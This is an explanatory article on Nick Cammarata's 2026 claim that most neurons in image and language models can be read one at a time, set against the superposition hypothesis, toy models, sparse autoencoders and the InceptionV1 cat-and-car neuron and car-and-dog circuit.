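# Nick Cammarata's claim that AI neurons are readable, and the dispute over superposition

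## What a neuron is and what superposition says

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI interpretability company Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. His main claim is that researchers can now understand most neurons, the smallest working parts of an AI model, by reading them one at a time, without first training a second model to untangle them. He says this holds for image models and for language models of up to trillions of parameters. For one language model he estimates that roughly nine in ten neuron sides have one main job. He calls the essay a "working hypothesis". Cammarata previously worked at OpenAI, where he started a project to explain neurons automatically. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found the circuit that became the founding example of superposition, the theory that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the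 concepts overlap. He now argues that he and much of the field misread that evidence. A news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), lists Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind among the researchers who remain unconvinced.

The essay belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts. Nobody designs those parts by hand. Training adjusts billions of numbers, the weights, until the network's outputs are good, and it leaves no record of what any weight is for. So researchers have to pick a unit to study, and the neuron is the obvious candidate. Call a neuron readable if a short description states what it responds to or what it does. (Studies test this in different ways, and their results depend on the test.)

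### One neuron, step by step

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it, and after the last layer the model converts the result into a prediction of the next token. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately through a wide row of neurons. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a small model by current standards, has 36 such rows of 12,288 neurons each, or 442,368 neurons in total. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website of single-neuron experiments, has tested all of them one by one.

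Each neuron in a model of this kind owns three fixed weight vectors, which researchers usually call gate, up and down. If x is the vector that reaches the MLP layer, the neuron does the following:

1. It takes the dot product gate · x, which is large and positive when x points the same way as the gate vector.
2. It passes that number through a function called SiLU (or Swish), defined as SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). Large positive numbers come through almost unchanged. Negative numbers come out close to zero, never lower than about −0.28.
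3. It takes a second dot product, up · x.
4. It multiplies the two results. The product is the neuron's activation, a single number.
5. It adds the activation times the down vector, the neuron's output vector, to the residual stream.

The neuron's contribution is SiLU(gate · x) × (up · x) × down. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) use the same formula in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting such neurons, but call up and down "in" and "out".

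A neuron's output vector is fixed after training, and only its activation changes from token to token. The neuron can therefore push the residual stream only along one line, in either direction and by varying amounts. It can detect one thing and write another. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) suggests that a neuron detects one concept in the residual stream, such as an early guess at the next token, and writes a concept in response. A full description of a neuron thus covers both what it detects and what it writes.

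Much of the interpretability literature predates neurons that can push backwards. Many older networks used ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so their neurons were either off or positively active. In a gated neuron, the second dot product, up · x, can have either sign. If gate · x is 3, SiLU turns it into about 2.86. If up · x is 2, the activation is then about 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7 times its output vector. If up · x is −2, it subtracts the same amount. These two directions are the neuron's poles, and Cammarata's nine-in-ten estimate counts them separately. Qwen3-8B has 884,736 poles.

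The algebra gives a good reason for counting this way. When gate · x is large and positive, SiLU hardly changes it, so the activation is close to the product of gate · x and up · x. Any product ab equals ¼[(a + b)² − (a − b)²]. The positive pole is therefore strongest when x lies along the sum of the gate and up vectors, and the negative pole is strongest when x lies along gate minus up. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats the sum and the difference as a neuron's two effective input directions. If gate and up have equal length but point in different directions, their sum and difference are at right angles. The two poles may then respond to unrelated patterns, but this doesn't make the neuron tangled, because it has two detectors that share an output vector.

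A positive activation can also arise when the gate value and up · x are both negative. Such activations tend to be small, because SiLU keeps the first factor close to zero, but they can carry meaning. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B whose output vector matches the word "again". They ran the model on about 20 million tokens of text. In 67.7% of cases the gate value was positive and the up value negative, so the neuron lowered the score for "again", usually where the next word was another adverb, such as "meanwhile" or "instead". When both values were positive, they found no obvious pattern. When both were negative, 17.34% of the time, the strongest cases were places where "again" was a plausible next word, for instance after "once". This neuron's positive activations thus include a readable group and one that Gerstner and Schütze could not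 interpret, and a tool that showed only the largest activations would have missed the readable group.

### Polysemantic neurons and one explanation for them

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known case is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Polysemanticity is an observation that depends partly on the observer, who has to judge what counts as unrelated. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, acknowledges that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one takes a single concept to be.

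Superposition is a hypothesis about the cause. The standard statement of it is *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper mostly by researchers at Anthropic. The hypothesis relies on the idea of a feature, which is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle, a dog's snout, or a mention of a particular person. The paper gives no firm definition of a feature but considers three candidates. The first counts any function of the input, which would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", and that seems wrong. The second counts only concepts that people understand, which would exclude, say, an unknown chemical regularity that a protein-folding model had learned. The third counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Elhage and colleagues used the third, though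 they granted that it is slightly circular.

That choice affects the argument over Cammarata's essay. Under the third definition, the ideal network has one neuron per feature, so a neuron that mixes features is by definition compressing what the ideal network would keep in separate neurons. Someone who takes the trained neuron as the natural unit will instead ask what the members of the mixture have in common.

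The next assumption is that features correspond to directions. Each feature i has a vector wᵢ in the space of a layer's activations, and when several features are present, the layer holds the sum of their vectors, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. An m-dimensional space can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition is the claim that networks represent more than m features by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The number of directions that can all be within a small fixed tolerance of perpendicular to each other grows exponentially with m. But because they are not exactly perpendicular, the features interfere, and each active feature makes many others appear faintly present.

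If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in several features, so superposition implies polysemanticity. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, cat and car, with the cat direction (1, 1) and the car direction (1, −1). The first neuron's activation rises for both features, while the second's rises for cats and falls for cars. Both neurons are polysemantic, yet there are only as many features as neurons, the two directions are at right angles, and the sum and difference of the activations recover each feature exactly. Under Elhage and colleagues' formal test, features are in superposition if the matrix WᵀW, which lists the overlaps between feature vectors, has no inverse. Here W is the matrix whose columns are the feature vectors. In the cat-and-car layer, WᵀW has an inverse, so the features are not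 in superposition.

A neuron can also look polysemantic because it tracks a single thing the observer has no word for, or because it began by detecting one pattern and came to detect related ones. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to this second process, which he calls recursive generalization. His example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", a phrase that does not contain "iy". Each step was small, but someone who saw only the end result would find an odd mixture.

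These explanations differ on which features should share a neuron. Under superposition, as Cammarata describes it, a network combines unrelated features in one neuron merely because they do not interfere with each other. Many such groupings would work almost equally well, so a researcher learns almost nothing from knowing which features share a neuron. In the toy models, interference is preferentially between features that never occur together, while features that tend to occur together get perpendicular directions if there is room. Under recursive generalization, the features in a neuron are related, so knowing which ones share it is informative.

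It makes more sense to look for readable units among MLP neurons than among the coordinates of the residual stream. One could rotate all the vectors in the residual stream, undo the rotation in the weights that read them, and have the same model, so a single coordinate there has no special standing. The model applies its nonlinear function to each MLP neuron separately, which singles out those axes as what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. This makes training more likely to line features up with neurons, but does not guarantee it. Superposition might also hold in one of these places and not the other. An MLP layer is usually several times wider than the residual stream it writes to, so its neurons' output vectors cannot all be perpendicular, even if every neuron is perfectly readable.

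### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest instructive case of superposition packs three features into a plane. The best arrangement, if the features are equally important and equally rare, is an equilateral triangle, with the vectors 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Each vector has length 1, and the dot product of any two is the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −½. The toy model compresses the feature strengths x = (x₁, x₂, x₃) into two numbers, h = Wx, and then estimates the original strengths with x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is an adjustable offset that can be zero here. With b at zero, the model reads out feature 1 by taking the dot product of h with w₁ and replacing a negative result with zero.

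| Features present | Dot products with w₁, w₂, w₃ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at full strength | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 at full strength | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1 at full strength, 2 at 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| all three at full strength | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, recovery is perfect, because the interference on the other two is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. When two features are active, each is reduced by half the other's strength. Two full-strength features therefore both come back at half strength, and a feature no more than half as strong as the other comes back as zero. Three equally strong features cancel completely.

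Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is either absent or at full strength, and is present in one input out of a hundred, independently of the others. Of the inputs that contain any feature, about 99 in 100 contain exactly one, and the triangle handles those without error. Its average squared error is about 0.00015. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and always guess the average for the third, which gives an error of 0.0099, about 65 times as large. If each feature is present half of the time, the triangle does worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.25 for dropping a feature. The two strategies have equal error when each feature is present in one input out of three.

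The ReLU is essential to the triangle. Without it, a feature active on its own would produce −½ on each of the other two readouts. With each feature active one time in a hundred, the triangle's error would rise to about 0.015, which is worse than dropping a feature. Elhage and colleagues conclude more generally that a purely linear model never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

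If we treat the two coordinates of h as neurons, the first takes the value 1 for feature 1 and −½ for features 2 and 3. The second takes the value 0 for feature 1, about 0.87 for feature 2 and about −0.87 for feature 3. Neither neuron responds to only one feature. A researcher who collected the inputs that make the first neuron negative would find a mix of features 2 and 3. If those features were cat faces and car fronts, the neuron would seem to respond to two unrelated things. Each feature still has its own distinct direction, but the three directions can't each line up with a separate neuron because there are only two neurons.

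Splitting the neurons into poles reduces the mixing slightly. The second neuron's positive pole represents feature 2 and its negative pole represents feature 3, which leaves one mixed pole out of four. That is unsurprising with three features and four poles, and splitting would not help much in a layer with many times more features than poles. Still, a count by poles can show less mixing than a count by whole neurons even where superposition is present.

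The axes in this example are arbitrary, since the hidden layer applies no nonlinear function and one could rotate the triangle freely. To study real neurons, Elhage and colleagues also trained toy networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer. Many features then lined up with single neurons. As the researchers made the features rarer, neurons went from holding one feature to holding several, and one network could contain both kinds. Small networks also computed the absolute values of their inputs while the features were in superposition, so networks can use superposition for calculation as well as storage.

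In larger versions of the first model, with five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, training keeps only the two most important features when features are common. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it keeps four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon overlap positively, by about 0.31 if the vectors have length 1. A ReLU alone does not remove this overlap, so the trained models learn a negative offset b that pushes it below zero, where the ReLU removes it.

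The mathematics is not in dispute. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a more recent study of the same toy model, states that the feature vectors can all be perpendicular as long as the network represents no more features than its width, and that beyond that point they have to overlap. This depends on how many features the network represents, not how many exist in the world, and a network short of room might represent fewer, coarser features instead of overlapping them. Cammarata reports something like this for image models, where a small network has one neuron for many kinds of car. The toy models cannot show which course a real network takes, because their designers decide in advance what the features are, how rare they are, and that the network's only task is to reproduce them. Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

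### Why a second model seemed necessary

If a layer of a trained network represents more features than it has dimensions, no rotation of its axes will give each feature its own coordinate. Researchers then need to find more directions than the layer has dimensions, using only its activations and without knowing the features in advance. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, simple network that researchers train on the recorded activations of the first.

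An SAE has a dictionary of M directions d₁, …, d_M, where M is much larger than the dimension of the activation vector h. An encoder turns h into M non-negative numbers f₁, …, f_M, commonly through one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. A decoder then rebuilds the vector as ĥ = f₁d₁ + … + f_M d_M, plus a constant. In the basic version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + … + f_M)

while holding the dictionary directions to a fixed length, as otherwise the SAE could shrink the f's for free by lengthening the directions. The first term punishes errors of reconstruction. The second puts a price on every active entry, and λ sets the price. With a low λ the SAE copies h accurately but uses many entries at once, which defeats the purpose. With a high λ it uses few entries and loses detail. If features are rare, a good compromise should give each one its own dictionary entry, and researchers then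 label the entries by looking at the texts or images that activate them.

In the three-feature example, the ideal dictionary is w₁, w₂, w₃. The SAE turns two numbers into three, of which usually only one is above zero, so three clean units replace the mixed neurons. But the result depends on the training objective. When features 1 and 2 are both at full strength, h is w₁ + w₂, which is also a vector of length 1. Describing h with w₁ and w₂ incurs a penalty of 2λ, one λ for each active entry. With a spare entry pointing along w₁ + w₂, the penalty would be only λ, so training favors adding a unit for the combination, although the network has no such feature. Sparsity is therefore a reasonable but fallible guide to a network's features.

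A transcoder is closely related to an SAE, which is trained to reconstruct its input vector. The transcoder is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using a large set of learned units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can use it in place of the layer's computation and trace paths through its units instead of through the neurons.

The case for this approach looked strong in 2023. Cammarata recalls that in Anthropic's study of a small one-layer language model that year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the interpretability rubric, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Superposition explained why reading neurons had failed and suggested a next step. The drawback is that the researcher studies a substitute, which must be trained, reproduces the original only approximately, and has units that reflect the chosen penalty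 and dictionary size as well as the network.

Cammarata accepts that there may be no alternative if networks really are knotted, but he disputes that they are. He starts with the image model InceptionV1, where he and his colleagues had found the examples that persuaded many people that networks are knotted.

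## The cat-and-car neuron and the car-and-dog circuit

InceptionV1 is a 2014 image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, to identify the main object in a photograph. It has around 10,000 neurons, according to Distill, the online journal that published much of the early research on it. The neurons are arranged in layers with names from mixed3a to mixed5b. Each neuron works like a small template that the network slides across the image, using the same weights at every position and giving a high value wherever its pattern occurs. Each layer computes its values from the layer before and then applies a ReLU.

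In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed studying this network neuron by neuron. They were mostly optimistic, having found neurons for curves and dog heads and read parts of the network's method directly from the weights. They called their general claims "deliberately speculative". Two of their examples gave reasons to be less optimistic, and these became better known than most of the paper.

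### What *Zoom In* showed

One example was neuron 55 in layer mixed4e (4e:55). An earlier Distill article, *Feature Visualization* (2017), had shown computer-generated pictures of what activates it, including cats, foxes and cars. *Feature Visualization* took such mixtures as a sign that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. Olah and colleagues described the neuron as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They decided that these had nothing in common, since the pictures showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". Such neurons make circuits harder to trace, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* now uses the example to introduce the idea to beginners.

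The other example was a circuit. Neuron 447 in layer mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows above wheels, and the diagram in *Zoom In* connects it to three neurons in the layer before (mixed4b 237, 373 and 491). In the next layer, mixed4d, Olah and colleagues found the car signal spread over several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs (the diagram shows three, 241, 277 and 417), rather than kept in one car neuron. They named this superposition and explained it as a way to save neurons. Photos rarely contain both a car and a dog, so a later layer could still tell which of the two had activated the shared neurons.

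The circuit was the more important example for the theory, because a neuron that responds to cats and cars might only show that the network never learned to separate them. In the circuit, the network had already separated cars from dogs and then seemed to merge them again, which is why Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons "in some sense, deliberate". They showed the car signal entering the dog neurons, but not the other half of the mechanism, in which a later neuron gets it back out.

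### How researchers picture what a neuron detects

Both readings relied on feature visualization, a technique for generating an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The weights stay fixed and the pixels change:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and record the neuron's activation.
3. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation.
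4. Change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeat many times.

The technique is useful because it separates what causes a neuron to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. A photo that activates a neuron contains much that doesn't affect the neuron, whereas this procedure adds only what raises the activation. The plain version produces images full of fine-grained noise that activate the neuron but look like nothing recognisable. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image at each step so that only patterns robust to these changes survive. Each constraint builds in an assumption about what images should look like, so it also affects the result.

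The procedure also climbs to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest or most typical one, so a training set full of dogs can bias the pictures. ImageNet has about a hundred breeds of dog, so InceptionV1 has many neurons for fur, snouts and dog heads, and noise has many ways to become slightly more dog-like. Once a patch looks faintly like fur, adding a snout and then eyes raises the activation further. Cammarata thinks this happened with the car-and-dog circuit and that the process got stuck among dog images, according to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report of 16 October 2026. A neuron that responds equally to dogs and cars can thus end up with a set of dog pictures.

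This bias cannot fully explain the case of 4e:55, because its pictures did include cars. They came from a version of the technique that generates several images at once and rewards them for differing from each other. *Feature Visualization* measured the difference with Gram matrices. A Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of the network's detectors activates together, summed over all positions in the image. The sum discards most information about where things are, so the reward favours images with different textures and parts more than images with different layouts. The method might well show a neuron's preferred outline once in fur and once in car bodywork, and it would also produce fur and bodywork for a neuron that detects cats and cars separately. These pictures are therefore poor evidence against a shared shape. *Feature Visualization* also warned that the pressure to differ can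 add unrelated things, such as eyes.

They had also corrected a mistake much like the one Cammarata now alleges. The basic picture for neuron 143 in mixed4a looked like the top of a dog's head, but more varied pictures and real photos showed that the neuron responded mostly to fur texture. One of the photos that activated it was of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether InceptionV1 processes generated pictures the way it processes photos. They used the units for its output classes, such as crocodiles, because what each of these units should detect is known in advance. For each class, they compared the activations that photos and generated pictures caused in earlier layers. In the first two thirds of the network, the activations for crocodile photos resembled those for generated crocodile pictures about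 as little as they resembled those for photos of other classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. A generated picture can thus activate the right unit through earlier activations that photos seldom cause.

Cammarata's newer pictures are an attempt to fix this. Leiphone reports that his team tuned the constraints so that the process follows the activation paths of real images. But Geirhos and colleagues also raise a problem that better pictures can't solve, which is that a neuron's function depends partly on the later neurons that receive its output. They cite a neuroscience finding about units that looked like edge detectors, but whose outgoing connections showed that they helped to tell whether a shaded surface was convex or concave.

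### A V shape

From the new pictures, Cammarata concludes that 4e:55 detects a V shape rather than cats or cars. Leiphone lists several things that activate it, including the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame, the tapering fronts of cars and V-shaped sprays of water from fireboats. Round faces, balls and wheels make its activation negative. On this reading, the old pictures showed whiskers because cats and dogs are so common in the training photos that the process generating the pictures added animal details to the V.

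InceptionV1 uses ReLU, which turns any negative value into zero before it reaches the next layer, so the neuron cannot signal to later layers that something is round. The round shapes still show what counts, under the neuron's weights, as evidence against its pattern. I see no obvious reason why a neuron that combined cats and cars arbitrarily would have a coherent opposite, so I would expect its most negative images to be a jumble.

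If the V reading is right, a round-faced cat, with or without whiskers, should activate the neuron less than a fox does. A car should activate it more from the front than from the side, where the wheels show. The description in *Zoom In* fits the prediction about cars, since it mentions only their fronts. Cat legs, another of the old categories, are harder to fit. Leiphone's list doesn't include them, though two legs that meet at an angle might count as a V.

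People can find a shared property after the fact for almost any set of images. Suppose a researcher has 50 candidate descriptions, and each has a 10% chance of fitting any category of image, independently of the others. With two categories, such as cat faces and car fronts, there is a 39% chance that at least one description fits both. With five categories, the chance that at least one fits them all is only about 0.05%. Flames and water jets therefore strengthen the case considerably, if "V shape" is a strict description. If each description fits half of all categories, the chance of a match across five is about 80%. A match under a loose definition would prove little, because ears, roofs, collars and receding roads all contain lines that meet at an angle. It also matters whether Cammarata settled on the V before or after he saw the flames, which Leiphone does not report. The foxes don't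 count as a new success, because they were already in the 2017 pictures.

*Feature Visualization — Appendix* describes another InceptionV1 neuron, which responds to both turtle shells and fretted instruments. It is easy to think of a feature they share, such as a grid of lines. That may well be what the neuron detects, but thinking of an explanation doesn't test it.

For their curve detectors, Olah and colleagues set a much higher standard, with seven kinds of evidence. Most of them carry over to a supposed V detector:

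| Test | Expected for a V detector | Expected for an arbitrary mixture | Does Leiphone report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos that activate the neuron | Unrelated objects with a V outline | Cats and cars, with or without a V | Partly: foxes, flames, water jets |
| Photos that push it negative | A coherent opposite, such as round shapes | No coherent opposite | Yes |
| Simple drawings | A plain V activates it and a circle does not | A plain V has little effect | No |
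| Rotated images | The response fades as the V turns | The response depends on whether the cat or car is still recognisable | No |
| Incoming weights | Detectors for slanted edges, arranged to meet at a point | Separate groups for cat parts and car parts | No |
| Outgoing weights | Later neurons for many kinds of pointed things | Later neurons for cats and for cars | No |

The most useful cases are a V with no cat or car in it and a cat or car with no V, because the two explanations predict different responses to them. The flames and water jets are examples of the first, and round faces come close to the second. These cases support the V reading beyond the two old pictures it fits, but there is less evidence for it than there was for the curve detectors. Olah and colleagues even set the weights of artificial curve detectors by hand and found that they behaved much like the real ones.

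The neuron might also respond to a plain V, but more strongly to one with whiskers. To find out, researchers could ask people who haven't seen the activations to rate a random sample of photos for how clearly each shows a V, and then check how much of the variation in activation the ratings explain.

### Cars and dogs that face the camera

Cammarata explains the car-and-dog circuit by pose. He thinks the mixed4d neurons that looked like dog detectors respond to things that face the camera and look symmetrical. His team did examine the connections in this circuit. Leiphone reports that automated agents traced gradients through it and ran ablations, switching parts off to see what changed. The agents found that the car signal, now marked as front-facing, continues into deeper layers and eventually splits between circuits that classify cars and circuits that classify dogs.

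*Zoom In* itself contains some support for this. Olah and colleagues had traced separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which inhibit each other over several layers before later neurons combine them. A network that distinguishes the direction a head faces could plausibly also have neurons for frontal views. But neuron 447 detects windows above wheels, which are visible from the side as well as the front. A full account would explain why such a detector should excite neurons for frontal views.

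Cammarata also argues that the network doesn't use the supposed hiding place, since "nothing reads that combination". To see what reading it would involve, suppose a car raises three shared neurons to (1, 1, 1), while each kind of dog raises only one of them to 2, giving (2, 0, 0) for instance. A later neuron could add the three values, subtract 2 and apply a ReLU. It would output 1 for a car and 0 for any of the dogs, recovering the car signal even though none of the three neurons responds only to cars. A photo with both a car and a dog would give 3, so the scheme needs the two to appear together rarely. If the network stored a hidden car signal, some later neuron should have weights that perform a similar calculation.

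Cammarata's denial is narrower than it may sound. InceptionV1 recognises cars, and each layer computes only from the one before, so information about cars must pass through mixed4d. If that layer has no dedicated car neuron, several neurons must carry the information together. Cammarata says later car circuits receive part of it from the front-facing neurons. But neurons can carry information jointly without superposition. Neurons for wheels, windows, shiny surfaces and frontal views could together identify a car while each kept its own meaning, which Cammarata calls ordinary composition. Superposition would require the car signal to travel on neurons whose main meaning has nothing to do with cars.

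An ablation could separate the two explanations. If the supposed front-facing neurons hold a hidden signal for cars in general, switching them off should make the network worse at recognising cars from every angle. If they represent pose, it should mainly make the network worse at recognising frontal views, including those of things other than cars and dogs. Leiphone gives no figures for the ablations that Cammarata's team ran, so the size and pattern of the effects remain unclear. Even small effects would matter, because "nothing" is a strong claim about a network with so many connections. Even for the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues noted many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

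### What two examples can settle

Cammarata writes that the car-and-dog circuit was the only one of its kind that he and Olah showed, and the only one he ever saw. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second. This is a striking gap for a phenomenon that is supposed to be everywhere, but how much it proves depends on how hard people looked. Much of the field moved on to sparse autoencoders and similar tools, which do not require anyone to trace a feature from one neuron into several others and out again. Such a circuit would also be hard to recognise, since a researcher would have to identify both the group of neurons and whatever uses its output without knowing the hidden feature in advance.

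If both rereadings are right, superposition loses its founding example in a real network. They would also cast doubt on other neurons that researchers called polysemantic based on the same kind of pictures. But Olah and colleagues, who knew this network better than almost anyone, had considered a shared feature and ruled it out.

The rereadings would not show that superposition is absent from other networks, or even from other parts of InceptionV1. They would not affect the mathematics of the toy models either, and the case against studying neurons never rested on these two examples alone. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists the observations that turned researchers away from neurons in language models. Several studies found neurons that activated on many unrelated inputs. Automated explanations often fitted poorly, and they changed with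 the dataset. Representations seemed to shift from layer to layer, and recalling facts seemed to involve many neurons at once. Each of these observations needs its own answer, whatever 4e:55 detects.

Two readable cases also don't explain the deepest part of InceptionV1. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes the pictures for the network's last layer, mixed5b, as "mostly nonsensical collages", and Cammarata agrees that almost none of the neurons there were easy to interpret. He blames the network's architecture and tested that explanation by retraining the model.

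## Retraining the old image model

Cammarata thinks the old design kept the later layers of InceptionV1 from learning well, so he retrained it with design improvements made since 2014, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret. He calls the retrained model the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands, and he has put it online for others to browse.

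Researchers had developed the improvements to help deep layers learn, so the gain in readability was a side effect. Leiphone cites ConvNeXt, a 2022 image model, as an example of a modern design and reports that more than 99% of the neurons in its last layer are also readable.

The result counts against the idea that InceptionV1 mixed concepts because it had too few neurons. The retrained model is no larger and learned from the same photos, so a shortage of neurons should have produced the mixtures again. However, a model's design could also affect how much each layer must represent. If the newer design has a residual stream, as ConvNeXt does, information can bypass a layer, which leaves that layer's neurons less to represent. Some of the overlap might then have moved into the stream.

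Newer designs don't seem to guarantee readable neurons, either. ResNet, an image model from 2015, popularised residual connections as a way to train very deep networks. Dreyer (2024), in *PURE*, found polysemantic units in ResNets trained on ImageNet. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one of them, neuron 1929 in the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, which responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. Better pictures might reveal a shared pattern here, as Cammarata thinks they did for the cat-and-car neuron. But he changed both his tools and the network, so part of the improvement would then be due to the tools.

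| | Older tools | Newer tools |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | Almost no readable neurons in the last layer (Leiphone cites an estimate of 5%) | Many more readable neurons, but the deep layers are still messy |
| Newer design | Not reported | 99–100% readable in the last layer |

Only a comparison of the two results in the right-hand column isolates the effect of the design. Cammarata retrained the original design, and its deep layers came out messy again, so the design matters, but it's hard to know how much without a percentage for that model. The summary of his essay also gives no test for "easily interpretable" and doesn't identify who or what applied one. Any strict test would probably produce borderline cases, and a figure near 100% leaves little room for them.

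### Too few neurons

The retrained model had enough room, so a network without enough room is the harder test. If superposition is right, such a network should keep many fine distinctions and use the same neuron for unrelated things. Sharing a neuron between cats and cars carries little risk, because other neurons, such as those for wheels, can indicate which of the two is present. Sharing one between two kinds of car is riskier, because fewer other neurons respond differently to the two. Cammarata instead expects related things to share a neuron and the network to use coarser concepts.

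He trained versions of the new model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. As the networks get larger, many neurons for specific cars replace the single neuron for many kinds of car. If "size" means the number of weights, which grows roughly with the square of a network's width, the largest version has only about 17 times as many neurons per layer as the smallest.

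Leiphone reports that in a more severe version of the test, Cammarata cut layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream around it, so all information about a given position in the image had to pass through those ten numbers to reach later layers. All ten neurons were readable. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two neurons for round shapes replaced a more complicated set.

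This is good evidence against arbitrary mixing, at least in these networks, but it doesn't rule out superposition in the formal sense of Elhage and colleagues. Suppose three neurons respond to fur, large size and water, and a network uses them to recognise four animals:

| Animal | Fur | Large | Water | How a later neuron could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal | 1 | 1 | 1 | fur + large + water − 2 |
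| Otter | 1 | 0 | 1 | fur + water − large − 1 |
| Bear | 1 | 1 | 0 | fur + large − water − 1 |
| Shark | 0 | 1 | 1 | large + water − fur − 1 |

After a ReLU, each formula gives 1 for its own animal and 0 for the other three. Every neuron is perfectly readable, but the network represents four animals in three dimensions, so their directions can't be independent, and they interfere. Adding the activations for a bear and a shark gives (1, 2, 1) across the three neurons, and the seal detector then gives 2 although there is no seal.

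Cammarata would call this composition. Whether it is also superposition depends on whether the animals are features in their own right. Elhage and colleagues counted a property as a feature if a large enough network would reliably have a neuron for it, and Cammarata's large networks have neurons for specific cars. If his small networks can still tell those cars apart, they represent them through combinations of neurons, and by that definition they may well be using superposition. If they can't, they have dropped the finer features, as the toy models also do when features are common. Measuring accuracy on each kind of car at each network size would help to decide between these possibilities.

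The original network shows some evidence of such combinations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to its early layers and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the set researchers had found among single neurons. It also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. A curve at an angle between two existing detectors might simply activate both moderately, an orderly pattern that someone studying each neuron alone would miss. Cammarata grants that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*.

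An image classifier may also be an easy case. ImageNet's standard set has 1,000 labels, and the last layer of the original InceptionV1 has 1,024 neurons, enough for one per label. The full-size model therefore has little need for superposition in that layer, and a clean last layer is weak evidence that networks avoid superposition when neurons are scarce. The smaller versions are more informative. If the full-size model is the largest of the series and "size" means weights, the smallest has about 60 neurons for the same 1,000 labels. Each training photo has only one label, so the labels are rare and never occur together, which are the conditions that favour superposition in the toy models. But the small networks can also avoid superposition by representing coarse properties instead of individual labels. Even ten on-off neurons have 1,024 possible patterns, so a few dozen coarse properties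 can distinguish a thousand labels reasonably well.

### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Coarser concepts don't explain a neuron that responds to things no single concept covers. Cammarata attributes such neurons to recursive generalization, in which related offshoots grow during training and can then grow offshoots of their own. In his language-model example, "iy" leads to "diy" through spelling, which then leads to "do it yourself" through meaning.

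The idea comes from a short passage in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper that Cammarata worked on. The paper studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures from the internet with their captions. CLIP can read words that appear in pictures, and many of its neurons respond to a subject in photos, drawings and writing. Some of the polysemantic neurons had suspicious links between their subjects. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. The words look alike, but the things they refer to have little in common. Goh and colleagues called such neurons "conjoined" and suggested that the link might be left over from early training, when the model could not yet tell the words apart.

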